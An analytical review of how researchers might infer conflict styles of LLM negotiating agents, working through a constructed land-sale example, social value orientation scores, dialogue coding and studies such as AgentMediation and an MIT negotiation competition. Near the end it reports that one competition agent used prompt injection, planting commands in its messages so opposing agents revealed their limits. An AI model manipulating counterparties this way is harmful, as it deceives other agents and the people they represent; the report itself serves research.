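If an agent's answers about itself are a poor guide to its style, a researcher can look at its offers, messages and final deals instead. That works only if each style produces a pattern in the record that nothing else would produce. A small constructed negotiation is a good test of this because we can set every payoff in advance.

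### Five outcomes and their explanations

Suppose agent A sells the land for the landowner and agent B buys it for the hotel owner. They have agreed on the price but still have to divide two issues of ten units each. Issue X is the soil risk, and for each unit an agent wins, the other side pays a tenth of any clean-up bill. Issue Y is the handover date, and each unit moves it a week in the winner's favour. A unit of X is worth 6 points to A and 2 to B, while a unit of Y is worth 2 to A and 6 to B. If they fail to agree, each gets 10 points.

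| Outcome | A's share | A's points | B's points | Joint value | Style it suggests in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5 of X, 5 of Y | 40 | 40 | 80 | Compromising |
| Trade | 10 of X | 60 | 60 | 120 | Collaborating |
| Hard win for A | 10 of X, 8 of Y | 76 | 12 | 88 | Competing |
| A yields | 2 of X | 12 | 76 | 88 | Accommodating |
| No deal | None | 10 | 10 | 20 | Avoiding |

The last column gives the obvious interpretation, but each outcome has at least one other explanation. A may win 76/12 because A competes or because B gives in. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had language models bargain over supply contracts. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro faced models from other companies, it took 67% of the gains as the buyer but only 48% as the seller. A model's share therefore depends on its role and its opponent as well as its style.

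The trade doesn't require concern for the other side either. Two selfish agents can reach 60/60 if A holds out for X, B holds out for Y and neither can force the other to give up more. If there is no deal, A may have avoided the negotiation, or both sides may have competed until the talks collapsed.

### Even splits and failed searches

We would expect a compromising agent to split each issue evenly, but an even split may also come from an agent that tried to solve the problem and failed, as Pruitt and Rubin suspected of compromise. A wish for equal payoffs can't explain the split, because 60/60 is just as equal as 40/40 and better for both sides. A true compromiser would have to prefer meeting halfway on each issue even after seeing the trade that yields 60/60.

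*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* proposes almost the same test, with 100 units of each issue. An even split gives a joint value of 300, and the trade gives 400. The paper predicts that language models will settle for the split unless the protocol helps them, but it presents only an experimental design.

Results from other negotiations make it a serious possibility that agents fail to find better deals. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents negotiated several issues. They reached agreement 96.2% of the time, in an average of about six turns, but only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto optimal, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse. The average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. Deception explains little of that loss, which was 19.5% when agents disclosed their interests honestly and 21.6% when they did so strategically.

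On one of the issues, both sides wanted the same outcome and only had to notice this to get it. The paper describes this issue as the most diagnostic, and compares the agents' failures on it to a human bias towards assuming that interests conflict. An issue like this would be useful in the land sale too. Suppose both owners want to keep an old oak on the plot. If the agents agree to keep half of its branches, they have missed that the owners want the same thing, and "compromise" would be too generous a description of the result.

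In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026), two agents shared a pool of resources, and each had private projects that needed particular combinations of them. If together they asked for more than the pool contained, both got nothing. To check that the models could find the best solution, Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that every model had solved alone when given full information. In the scenarios with the most conflict, pairs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents still found the joint optimum in only 27.5% of rounds, and pairs of GPT-5 mini agents in 38.4%. When the goals were fully compatible, the figures were 79.4% and 86.9%.

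Yao and colleagues list defaulting to equal splits, which they call "perfunctory fairness", as one of four ways the agents failed. In the solo test, the models could do the arithmetic, so the difficulty came from working out a plan together. But the record of a single even split may look the same whether the agents lost track of a better plan or preferred to split evenly.

One way to find out is to show agent A both deals with all the payoffs and ask it to choose. If it picks 60/60, it probably missed the trade during the negotiation. If it still picks 40/40, the case for calling it a compromiser is stronger.

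### Generosity and poor skill

When A yields and the result is 12/76, A has given up all of Y and eight of the ten units of X. Conceding Y makes sense because it is worth little to A and a lot to B. But conceding the eight units of X loses A 48 points and gains B only 16, which generosity would justify only if A valued B's points more than three times as much as its own. Few principals would want an agent with those preferences, but many could end up with one that concedes this much by mistake.

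*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* reports that agents that knew the other side's priorities made offers that reflected them, but didn't reliably get anything back on their own priorities. Making the agents fill in a template with what they would give and what they wanted in return did not improve the deals. An agent like this could look generous because it conceded something the other side cares about and forgot to ask for what it wanted in return.

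Accepting a deal that breaks an explicit instruction is a clearer sign of poor skill. Liang and Xu told their agents to reject any contract that would lose money, but negotiations between the weakest models, such as GPT-4o-mini, ended in such a contract 19.2% of the time. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for flagship models. In the land sale, an agent told to take at least 10 points would make the same mistake if it accepted 8. This check wouldn't catch the agent that yields, because the 12 points it accepts are above the minimum.

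Another approach is to give the agent missing information in stages and see how much its results improve. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate a price with a simulated opponent whose rules the researchers had written. They measured how far each model's result fell short of the best possible strategy's. Then they gave the model the correct probabilities for the opponent's hidden limit, urgency and attitude, and finally the true values. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the shortfall remained even with the true values. For Claude Opus 4.6, 29% remained, and the rest came from poor inference and unavoidable uncertainty.

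Zhang and colleagues call the remaining shortfall a failure of control, which assumes that the model was trying to get the best price. A generous agent would also accept a worse price than it could get after learning the opponent's limit, so the test can rule out ignorance but can't distinguish inability from unwillingness. The model could also be swayed by the opponent's manner, which is different from being generous or ignorant of the payoffs. All 13 models did worse when the opponent's messages gave genuine clues to its attitude than when they didn't, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to friendly messages leading the models to concede too much and pressure making them brittle.

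### The missing strength of concern

Even a perfectly skilled agent would leave a problem for anyone trying to place it on the dual-concern plane. Suppose A chooses the deal with the highest value of

*a* × (A's points) + *b* × (B's points),

where *a* is its concern for itself and *b* its concern for B. Multiplying both concerns by 50 multiplies the value of every deal by 50, so the ranking stays the same. A's choices can therefore reveal the ratio *b*/*a* but not how large *a* and *b* are.

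Suppose A can choose any deal that both sides prefer to no deal. It keeps a unit of Y if 2*a* is greater than 6*b*, and a unit of X if 6*a* is greater than 2*b*. If *b*/*a* is below one-third, it keeps as much as it can and chooses 76/12. It chooses the trade if the ratio is between one-third and 3, and 12/76 if the ratio is above 3.

Neither the even split nor no deal is the best choice at any ratio of concern for the two sides. A collaborator, a compromiser and an avoider differ in how much they care, but if each cares equally about both sides, all three have a ratio of 1 and choose the trade. Economists would call this an identification problem, because different motives produce the same data, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help.

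The three types can be told apart once effort lowers A's payoff. Suppose an even split takes one round to agree and the trade takes six, because the agents have to discover each other's priorities. A loses 2 points of value each round. The split is worth 30 points to each side and the trade 50, beyond the 10 points each side gets without a deal. Suppose also that A's only options are these two deals and leaving.

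| Concern for each side | Even split | Trade | No deal | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = *b* = 1 | 60 − 2 = 58 | 100 − 12 = 88 | 0 | Trade |
| *a* = *b* = 0.1 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 0 | Even split |
| *a* = *b* = 0.02 | 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 | 2 − 12 = −10 | 0 | No deal |

The dual-concern model predicts this pattern. A trades when its concern is above 0.25, splits when it is between about 0.03 and 0.25, and walks away when it is lower.

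However, this result depends on the limited menu of offers. The 12/76 deal has a higher joint value than the even split, so if A could offer it and finish in one round, A would prefer to yield when its concern for itself and for B were both 0.1. Its choice would look accommodating even though it cared no more about B than about itself.

The choices also depend on the ratio of concern to cost. If each round costs *c*, A trades when its concern is above *c*/8 and leaves when its concern is below *c*/60. An agent with a concern of 0.1 and a cost of 0.2 makes the same choice as one with a concern of 1 and a cost of 2. To compare how much two agents care, a researcher would need to know that a round costs both of them the same.

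### When turns cost an agent nothing

People get tired and have other things to do, so another hour of bargaining is presumably a burden to them. A language model doesn't get tired, and the company or family using it pays for its computing time. If *c* is zero for the model, both thresholds fall to zero. Even an agent with a concern of 0.02 should then look for the trade, because the trade is worth 2 to it, compared with 1.2 for the split and 0 for no deal.

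In that case, the model predicts that a skilled agent that cares equally about both sides will never compromise or avoid. If such an agent still splits the difference or walks away, we need another explanation, such as a failed search or a habit from training. Training could also give an agent something that works like an aversion to effort, for example by rewarding short conversations, but an outside observer couldn't measure it directly.

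A researcher can try to add a penalty, but the kind of penalty matters. Liang and Xu told their agents how much less a deal would be worth with each round of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a deal in the second round is worth 90% of the same deal in the first. When Liang and Xu reduced the buyer's factor from 0.9 to 0.4 and kept the seller's at 0.9, the average negotiation fell from 3.39 rounds to 2.63.

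Discounting can't be used to measure the strength of concern, though, because it shrinks payoffs by the same proportion whether concern is strong or weak. For an agent with *a* = *b* = *k* and a factor of 0.9, the split is worth 60*k* in the first round and the trade is worth 0.9⁵ × 100*k*, or about 59*k*, in the sixth. *k* cancels out, so agents with strong and weak concern both choose the split. At a factor of 0.95, both choose the trade. Telling them apart requires a deduction that doesn't scale with the agent's concern, such as 2 points per round.

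Liang and Xu also point out that the principal's cost of delay is separate from the patience written into the prompt. The landowner may lose money every month the plot stays unsold, but a round between two agents takes seconds. Whoever writes the prompt decides how patient the agent is, so a quick settlement for half may reflect the prompt writer's decision rather than the agent's style.

A time limit may have little effect on AI agents unless they are repeatedly reminded of it. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer. GPT-5.1-chat-latest closed 98% to 100% of deals when limited to five to nine turns, but 4% when limited to four to six minutes and told the limit only at the start. The agents had no clock, and telling them the remaining time at every turn raised the rate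 to 32%. Repeatedly reminding them to act with urgency, without giving any numbers, raised it further.

Anyone who saw only the 4% might conclude that these agents were stubborn or avoiding agreement, when they had probably failed to adjust to the time limit. The text would similarly need to state a cost per round at each turn, but then the agent's choices would partly reflect how it responds to reminders.

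### The social value orientation slider

Social value orientation (SVO) measures how someone weighs another's payoff against their own. Respondents choose between ways of dividing money or points instead of describing themselves. Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf introduced the usual version, a slider, in *Measuring Social Value Orientation* (2011). The slider has six main items, each offering a range of divisions between the respondent and a stranger. One item runs from 100 points for the respondent and 50 for the stranger to 50 for the respondent and 100 for the stranger.

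The score is an angle:

SVO = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept for oneself − 50)).

Murphy and colleagues worked out the angle that each type of perfectly consistent respondent would get, then put the cut-offs halfway between neighbouring types.

| Category | Goal | Consistent respondent | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | Highest payoff for the other | 61.39° | Above 57.15° |
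| Prosocial | Highest joint payoff or equal payoffs | 37.09° to 52.91° | 22.45° to 57.15° |
| Individualistic | Highest payoff for oneself | −7.82° to 7.82° | −12.04° to 22.45° |
| Competitive | Biggest lead over the other | −16.26° | Below −12.04° |

The slider is very repeatable in people. When 46 people took it twice, a week apart, their scores correlated at 0.915 and 89% stayed in the same category. Across the three SVO measures that Murphy and colleagues compared, about 59% of results were prosocial and 35% individualistic. The slider angle correlated at only 0.239 with cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

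The angle has the same limitation as the choices in the land sale. It depends on a ratio, and answering takes no effort, so agents with *a* = *b* = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0.02 have the same preferences on every item. Both would count as prosocial, and so would a compromiser with *a* = *b* = 0.1. The slider roughly measures an agent's position on the single line from selfish to generous that Thomas warned against in 1976. It may help distinguish competing from accommodating, but it can't separate collaborating, compromising and avoiding.

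Nine optional items distinguish prosocial respondents who want the highest combined payoff from those who want equal payoffs. Among 79 consistently prosocial people, 54% were closer to wanting equality. The distinction is useful when the two goals conflict, but in the land sale the trade is best for both, so a preference for equal payoffs wouldn't explain why an agent chose an even split instead.

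Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave the six main items to eight models, with nine options per item. Every model's average fell between about 8° and 37°, so some models scored as individualistic, others as prosocial, and none as altruistic or competitive. But the averages depended on how the researchers asked. With the options in their standard order, GPT-5.4 was self-interested when it chose as a participant and prosocial when it predicted what a participant would choose.

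Reversing the options also lowered scores on average, although GPT-5.4's rose. Part of the drop could come from a preference for options near the top of the list. A respondent that always chose the first option would score 30.5° in the standard order and 14.7° in the reverse order, moving from prosocial to individualistic. One that always chose the middle option would score about 23° and just qualify as prosocial. Researchers who use the slider on models should therefore run it in both orders, as with the TKI.

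Saponara and colleagues found that, on average, these scores had no relationship with the models' default play in a game where two players take turns either passing a growing pot or ending the game by taking most of it. Giving the models an SVO profile to act on changed their play, but this is evidence about instructed rather than default behaviour.

### Coding interests, rights and power

What people say in a negotiation might show things that the final deal doesn't. One established method, set out by William Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg in 1988, sorts statements by whether they appeal to interests, rights or power. For example, "I'm afraid of a claim over the soil" is about interests, "The law makes the buyer responsible" is about rights, and "I'll sell to someone else on Thursday" is about power.

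Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, used this method on disputes over an online purchase, both between people and between language models. They divided utterances into eight types, plus a residual one, and grouped the types as follows:

- **Cooperative:** proposals, concessions, statements of interests and positive expectations
- **Neutral:** facts and remarks about procedure
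- **Competitive:** appeals to rights and uses of power

They then calculated how each speaker responded to the other:

- Reciprocity = the speaker's replies that match a given kind of turn by the partner / all the partner's turns of that kind. They calculated this separately for cooperative and competitive turns.
- Escalation = competitive replies to non-competitive turns / all the partner's non-competitive turns.
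- De-escalation = non-competitive replies to competitive turns / all the partner's competitive turns.

Suppose B makes four competitive turns and six others. A replies competitively to three of the four and to one of the six. A's competitive reciprocity is 3/4, or 0.75, its de-escalation is 1/4, or 0.25, and its escalation is 1/6, or about 0.17. If every turn has one label and gets a reply, competitive reciprocity and de-escalation add up to 1, so reporting one of them is enough.

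Reciprocity can also mislead when read alone. An agent that makes threats on every turn has a competitive reciprocity of 1, although it isn't responding to anything. Its escalation is also 1, so the difference between the two rates is a better measure of matching. That difference is zero for this agent and 0.58 for A. A large difference suggests that the agent is copying its opponent, as people often do, and high rates of both suggest a competing style.

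The three groups don't correspond to the five styles. "If three million is what you can manage, I'll take three" is a concession, "Make it three and a half" is a proposal, and a remark about the soil risk expresses an interest. All three count as cooperative, so accommodating, compromising and collaborating fall into one group. An appeal to fairness counts as competitive, although a compromiser may well argue that splitting the difference is fair. Avoiding has no category, so a change of subject would probably count as a neutral or residual turn. The eight types preserve more of these differences, so researchers interested in style should report the types separately.

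GPT-4o labeled the data in this study with 81% overall accuracy. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, averaged 0.79 across the types and was lowest for positive expectations, at 0.69. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) reports the same overall accuracy for GPT-4.1 on the same kind of disputes.

The human check behind Kwon and colleagues' 81% figure was fairly lenient. Three annotators first tried to label 25 conversations themselves but agreed with each other too little. They then judged whether GPT-4o's labels were right, and the labels they approved became part of the answer key. People may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen, so the figure may be too high.

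A model that disagrees with a human coder may still be right. In *An Application of Large Language Models to Coding Negotiation Transcripts* (2024), a model matched human coders 70% of the time on one exercise. New coders who reviewed the disagreements sided with the model in 68% of cases, which implies a true accuracy of about 91%. On different exercises, the match rate fell to 65% and the estimated accuracy to 82%, so researchers should check the labels again for each new scenario.

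Labeling errors affect reciprocity and escalation more because each depends on pairs of turns. If each label is right 81% of the time and errors are independent, both labels are right in only about 66% of pairs. The groups are somewhat more reliable than this, since confusing a proposal with a concession doesn't change the group.

### Signs of each style

No final deal or single sentence identifies a style, but a combination of moves and words can rule out some of the alternatives. These are candidate signs for agent A in the land sale:

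| Style | Offers | Words | Explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | Holds on to Y as well as X, and concedes late | Threats and appeals to rights | B gives in without pressure |
| Collaborating | Offers Y in return for X, raising the joint value | Questions about B's priorities and reasons for its own | Both agents are selfish but skilled |
| Compromising | Proposes the midpoint on each issue, even after seeing the trade | Proposals to meet halfway | A doesn't understand the trade |
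| Accommodating | Gives up X for nothing, even after seeing a better deal that B would accept | Concessions and concern for B | A bargains badly or reacts to B's tone |
| Avoiding | Makes no offer when it could, or leaves when B's offer is worth more than 10 | Postponement and changes of subject | A is bluffing or has lost track of time |

Having two issues makes the signs of competing and accommodating fairly specific. A unit of Y is worth 2 to A and 6 to B, so a skilled agent in A's role that holds on to Y with no prospect of a better trade gives B's points less than a third of the weight of its own. Holding on to X is much weaker evidence of competing, because collaborators do that too. In a negotiation over a single price, this distinction disappears, and firmness could come from either competing or collaborating.

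Researchers can measure the size and timing of concessions in any negotiation with repeated offers. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) measures how rigidly a bargainer holds its position and whether its concessions come in bursts. In a house sale where any price from $225,000 to $235,000 would suit both sides, people who could exchange only offers scored about 0.60 to 0.65 on rigidity. GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, scored 0.04, which the researchers interpret as a tendency to yield too early. The low score would be a reasonable sign of accommodating if the researchers could rule out poor skill.

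There is also some evidence that models' offer patterns are stable. Zhang and colleagues sorted their 13 models into five bargaining patterns, based on how their offers moved, who closed the deal and how much they gained. The patterns were starting high and holding firm, starting high and then conceding, staying near the middle, accepting readily, and refusing. No model changed category when the simulated opponent behaved differently. A conflict style requires this kind of consistency, but the evidence is limited because the opponents were all variations on one simulator.

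However, these five patterns are not the five conflict styles. A model near the middle of a price range may be a compromiser, or it may be a collaborator with nothing to trade. The same models behaved differently when no acceptable deal existed. GLM-5.1 held firm in ordinary negotiations but sometimes went past its own limit when it should have walked away. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro conceded quickly but respected its limit. A single label such as "competing" or "accommodating" would describe neither model well.

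### Protocols that hide avoiding

The rules of a negotiation determine whether avoiding can appear in its record. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, an agent must make an offer, accept or reject in every round. Suppose the landowner's agent would otherwise put off discussing money. Repeating its demand for four million would look like competing, offering three and a half million to end the discussion would look like compromising, and accepting three million would look like accommodating. Rejecting comes closest to avoiding, but a hard bargainer might also reject.

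Liang and Xu's agents alternated offers until they agreed or reached ten rounds. In the main set of 2,160 negotiations between copies of the same model, 24 ended without a deal. An agent could cause this by repeatedly stalling or by refusing to concede, so we can't estimate use of the avoiding style from the outcome alone.

Other protocols give agents more room to avoid negotiating. Kwon and colleagues let their agents keep talking without making an offer, or walk away. Sehgal and colleagues' agents could send a message with an empty offer. Researchers could count such turns when an acceptable offer is already on the table, and check whether the agent is asking something useful or just changing the subject. Asking B when the hotel needs to open would be a step towards the trade, while repeatedly asking about the weather would look more like avoiding.

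An agent can also avoid one issue while settling another. A might agree on the handover date and never mention the soil risk, but only if offers don't have to cover the whole contract. The protocol would therefore have to accept partial agreements and specify who carries the risk if nobody raises it. It would also need an option to postpone or say nothing, with a stated consequence, because most chat systems produce a reply whenever it is their turn. Without these options, a low avoiding score may only reflect the rules. If agents have the options and never use them, researchers can start to conclude that the agents don't avoid conflict.

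## Do agents told to adopt a style or personality act on it?

An agent's style is hard to infer from its offers, so researchers can assign one in advance. They write a persona prompt, which tells the agent to act with a given personality or style, and compare agents that received different prompts. If the landowner's agent concedes more when told to accommodate than when told to compete, the instruction caused the difference.

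Telling an agent to adopt a style or personality may not change its behavior in the way the researcher wanted. When Han and colleagues told models to be agreeable, the models' self-descriptions changed a great deal, but their sycophancy hardly changed. A negotiating agent could similarly adopt a warmer or harsher tone and keep making the same offers.

### Five styles in Chinese civil disputes

*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* provides the fullest test of the five styles as instructions, using a simulation called AgentMediation. The simulation draws on 330 civil disputes published by China's Supreme People's Court, which left out the mediation talks to protect privacy. Language models play the mediator and the two to six parties. The parties state their claims, the mediator receives the established facts and drafts a solution, and everyone bargains over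 it for up to five rounds. The mediator then writes a final proposal, and the mediation succeeds only if every party accepts it.

In the main experiments, all the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3-0324, a model from March 2025. The researchers assigned a style to one randomly chosen party or to all parties. They defined each style by its level of assertiveness and cooperativeness and gave it a short description, such as putting one's own interests first. They repeated the experiment with GLM-4-Plus, a model from 2024. The table shows how often mediation succeeded.

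| Assigned style | DeepSeek, one party | DeepSeek, all parties | GLM, one party | GLM, all parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% | 71% | 71% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% | 42% | 18% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% | 69% | 45% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% | 79% | 75% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% | 78% | 82% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% | 80% | 87% |

The instructions affected outcomes as well as the agents' vocabulary. With DeepSeek, the success rate fell from 82% to 29% when one party was told to compete. Telling one party to use an avoiding style lowered the rate by 28 percentage points with DeepSeek but only two with GLM.

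However, the five instructions did not produce five distinct results. Collaborating and compromising were nearly indistinguishable, and collaborating did not succeed more often in either model. The samples are also smaller than the full 330 disputes. Nearly all the consensus and litigation-risk scores for these conditions are multiples of 0.25, which is what averaging over 100 disputes would produce. With 100 disputes per condition, the differences between 93% and 95%, and even between 82% and 88%, could easily be due to chance. Success rates also depend on which disputes are sampled. On another sample of 100, DeepSeek succeeded 92% of the time with no assigned style.

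The dual-concern model predicts that collaborators will do better than compromisers when a trade could benefit both sides. AgentMediation could not test this because its disputes have no payoffs, so nobody can calculate the joint value of a settlement. The mediator also drafts the solution, so two collaborating parties have less to discover for themselves.

### Two reluctant parties

When all the parties competed, success fell from 29% to 11%. The researchers interpret this as group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme together. But success requires everyone to accept, so negotiations with two reluctant parties should fail more often than those with one, even if neither party influences the other.

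A rough calculation that assumes the two parties decide independently comes close to the observed success rates when both compete or both avoid. Without an assigned style, each party accepts with a probability of √0.82, or about 0.91. If one competing party lowers the success rate to 0.29, that party accepts with a probability of 0.29 / 0.91, or about 0.32. Two competing parties would then both accept 0.32² of the time, or about 10%, and the observed rate was 11%. For two avoiding parties, the same calculation predicts 36%, and the observed rate was 37%.

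So the DeepSeek results can be explained without polarization. For GLM, the calculation predicts 25% for competing and 67% for avoiding, while the actual rates were 18% and 45%. The second gap is large, so GLM's avoiding parties may have made each other worse. The calculation treats the parties' decisions as independent, which they aren't, because both parties judge the same proposal. Still, any claim of polarization should at least explain the results better than this simple prediction does.

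### Rating scales that describe the styles

After each mediation, the model playing a party rated that party's satisfaction on a five-level scale, which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. Satisfaction averaged 53.35 when all the DeepSeek parties were accommodating and 58.67 when all were compromising. A separate judge model scored the accommodating parties' consensus at 75.50, slightly above the compromising parties' score. The researchers call this "surface-level consensus", in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied.

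The rating instructions alone could have produced this result. They define low satisfaction partly as cooperating to avoid conflict and accepting the outcome with private regret, while high satisfaction requires having stated one's position clearly. An agent told to put other people's interests first would find a description resembling its own instructions near the bottom of the scale. It could choose that rating because of the resemblance, without anything like dissatisfaction. With GLM, accommodating parties also reported slightly more satisfaction than parties with no assigned style (68.01 against 66.87).

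The judge also rated the risk that a dispute would end up in court. Under its criteria, frequent concessions and over-accommodation are signs of medium risk (50 points). But the DeepSeek mediations in which all parties were assigned the accommodating style averaged 16.75, the lowest risk of any style. Perhaps these parties didn't visibly suppress their demands, or perhaps the judge gave more weight to their having agreed. Checking the transcripts for concessions would show which explanation is right.

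Legal experts checked DeepSeek's ratings on 50 cases per measure. DeepSeek's agreement with the majority of three experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 means chance-level agreement), was 0.36 for satisfaction, 0.52 for consensus and 0.67 for litigation risk. The experts' agreement with each other on satisfaction was also low, at 0.34.

Another problem with the consensus scores is that they differ widely between the paper's two sets of results. The main results give all-competing DeepSeek parties a consensus score of 33, but a follow-up on 100 disputes with the same model and styles gives 3. For all-avoiding parties, the scores are 61 and 30. The paper does not explain these differences. The success rates hardly changed between the two sets, so they are the more dependable part of the study.

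### Obedience or a style

The researchers compared people with agents that had no assigned style. Legal experts reconstructed the talks in 20 disputes, and comparisons of the human and simulated versions on 18 points, such as clarity of claims and fairness, mostly ended in ties. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a test of whether parties given a style acted on it, for example by conceding less when competing than when accommodating.

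The one mediation that the paper prints in full shows why such a test would need care. A farmer called Zhang lost 34 sheep, worth about 50,000 yuan, after they ate contaminated corn outside a neighbour's shed. Zhang wanted the whole sum from Jian, who had been minding the sheep, and Jiang, who owned the corn. Jian said 10,000 yuan was the absolute limit, and Jiang set an absolute limit of 1,000. By the last round, Jian had agreed to pay 23,500 and Jiang 6,500, both more than their stated limits, while Zhang had offered to bear 15% of the loss.

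These shares add up to only 75% of the loss, and no agent pointed this out. The mediator's final proposal assigned the missing 12,500 yuan to Zhang, whose share rose to 40%. If Zhang accepted, the outcome would look very accommodating, although Zhang had never offered to give up that much. The transcript doesn't identify any party's style, which would be hard to guess from the settlement.

If a fuller check found that agents told to compete conceded less, it would show that they followed a description of competing, which matters to anyone who wants to control them. But a conflict style in Kilmann's sense is a habit, which people keep without being reminded at the start of every conversation, whereas this experiment's instructions supply the tendency that a questionnaire is meant to measure.

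One follow-up comes close to testing how firmly agents held their assigned styles. The researchers let agents reconsider their style after every turn and switch if they preferred another. With DeepSeek, success rose from 36% to 85% when all parties started as avoiding, but only from 8% to 9% when all started as competing. With GLM, it rose from 45% to 64% for avoiding parties and from 18% to 44% for competing ones. DeepSeek's avoiding style mostly stopped affecting success once agents could drop it, which looks like compliance with an instruction. But the paper doesn't report how many agents switched or which styles they chose, and inviting them to reconsider may itself encourage change.

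### Styles as a test for mediators

*SoCRATES*, published in June 2026, uses style instructions to make the task harder for AI mediators. Its 40 scenarios are based on real public disputes, and each scenario ended without agreement in three trial runs with no mediator. DeepSeek-V3.2, a model from late 2025, plays the disputants and in some conditions is told to compete, avoid or accommodate.

The main score is the mediator's "consensus gain", the share of the remaining disagreement that the mediator removes:

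Consensus gain = (consensus with mediator − consensus without) / (1 − consensus without) × 100.

All three styles lowered the gain. Across eight mediators, it fell by 19 to 64 points when disputants were told to compete and by 14 to 67 points when they were told to accommodate. The drop with accommodating disputants is surprising if such parties are supposed to be easy to reconcile, but the formula allows for opposite explanations.

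In a hypothetical example, competing parties might reach a consensus of 0.20 with or without a mediator, for a gain of 0. Accommodating parties might reach 0.90 alone and 0.85 with a mediator, for a gain of −50, because so little disagreement was left to remove. The second mediator would score worse although its parties nearly agreed. Comparing the disputants' consensus without a mediator would be a better test of whether they followed their instructions, since it should be higher for accommodating parties than for competing ones.

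The researchers put the style instruction in the scenario's background, which they describe as visible to all the parties and the mediator. An agent might then give way because it has read that the dispute is an accommodating one, and its opponent doesn't have to work out the style from its behaviour. In the land sale, this would be like giving the hotel owner a copy of the landowner agent's instructions.

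The researchers directly checked one instruction, the assigned level of emotional reactivity. Human annotators read pairs of conversations and picked the one in which a party was more reactive. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the disputant, their choices matched the assigned levels in 87.2% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. For conflict styles, the paper relies on earlier studies as validation. One of them, AgentMediation, measured outcomes but did not check how the agents behaved.

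### Warmth and dominance at MIT

An instruction doesn't have to name one of the five styles. In February 2025, MIT researchers held a competition in which people from around the world wrote prompts for negotiating agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 120,000 negotiations. *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, an MIT Sloan School of Management article by Walsh, gives the total for the later journal version as more than 180,000.

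Every agent negotiated with every other one over a chair's price, a rental contract and a job offer. The last two involved several issues, so the agents could create value by trading concessions on one issue for gains on another. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers chose it partly because it followed prompts more faithfully than other OpenAI models in pilot tests, which should make the effects of prompts easier to detect.

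GPT-4.5 then read each prompt and scored how much it emphasized warmth and dominance, from 0 to 100. One of the researchers rated some of the prompts independently as a check. Warmth meant friendliness and sympathy, but also an understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant assertiveness, competitive tactics and a focus on self-interest. The analysis estimated the effect of both scores at once:

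Outcome = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × warmth + *b*₂ × dominance + error.

Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals and left a better impression on their opponents. In negotiations with several issues, they also earned more points and created more joint value. This advantage came from avoiding breakdowns, because among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and warmth had no significant effect on joint value. To illustrate with invented numbers, if a failed negotiation scores zero, a warm agent that reaches a deal 80% of the time at 50 points averages 40, while a cold one that reaches a deal 60% of the time at 60 points averages 36.

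Dominant agents earned more points when they reached a deal, but joint value was somewhat lower. According to Walsh, aggressive agents were also more likely to end in an impasse. In the 2025 analysis, agents that lacked warmth were the ones more likely to do so, while dominance had no significant effect on the chance of a deal. For the landowner, a cold agent is therefore a greater risk to reaching a deal than a firm one. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, adds that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it can't walk away.

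The prompts changed the agents' language as well as their results. Warmth correlated with expressions of gratitude (0.67) and with words such as "we" (0.37). Dominant agents used fewer conditional phrases and asked more direct questions. The competition did not separately measure how agents conceded during negotiations.

These correlations compare prompts written by different people, and someone who writes a warm prompt may also write a better one in other ways. The analysis included only the two scores. The overall winner's prompt, for example, told the agent to prepare by analysing its role, the items, acceptable prices, the other side and its strategy. That agent reached a deal in 81% of negotiations and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed. If warm prompts tended to include more preparation of this sort, some of the benefit attributed to warmth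 would come from the preparation.

One of the best agents at claiming value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made opponents reveal their limits. Opponents rated it among the worst 4% of agents to deal with. It won its points by exploiting a security weakness, which doesn't require holding firm, so those points don't show that it had a strong competing style.

### From warmth to concern

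Vaccaro and Curhan use warmth as a proxy for concern for the other party and dominance as a proxy for concern for oneself, but they do not claim that negotiation theories reduce to these two dimensions. Their paper proposes a research programme and reports no new experiment.

They warn that displayed warmth isn't a disposition, and also that the numeric settings may not be evenly spaced. Raising warmth from 60 to 70 may change an agent more or less than raising it from 70 to 80, and the same setting may have different effects in different negotiations or on different models. They also expect agents to keep their persona better than people do when the other side is hostile. This is plausible for tone, but Zhang and colleagues found that all 13 of their models did worse when the opponent expressed its attitude in its messages.

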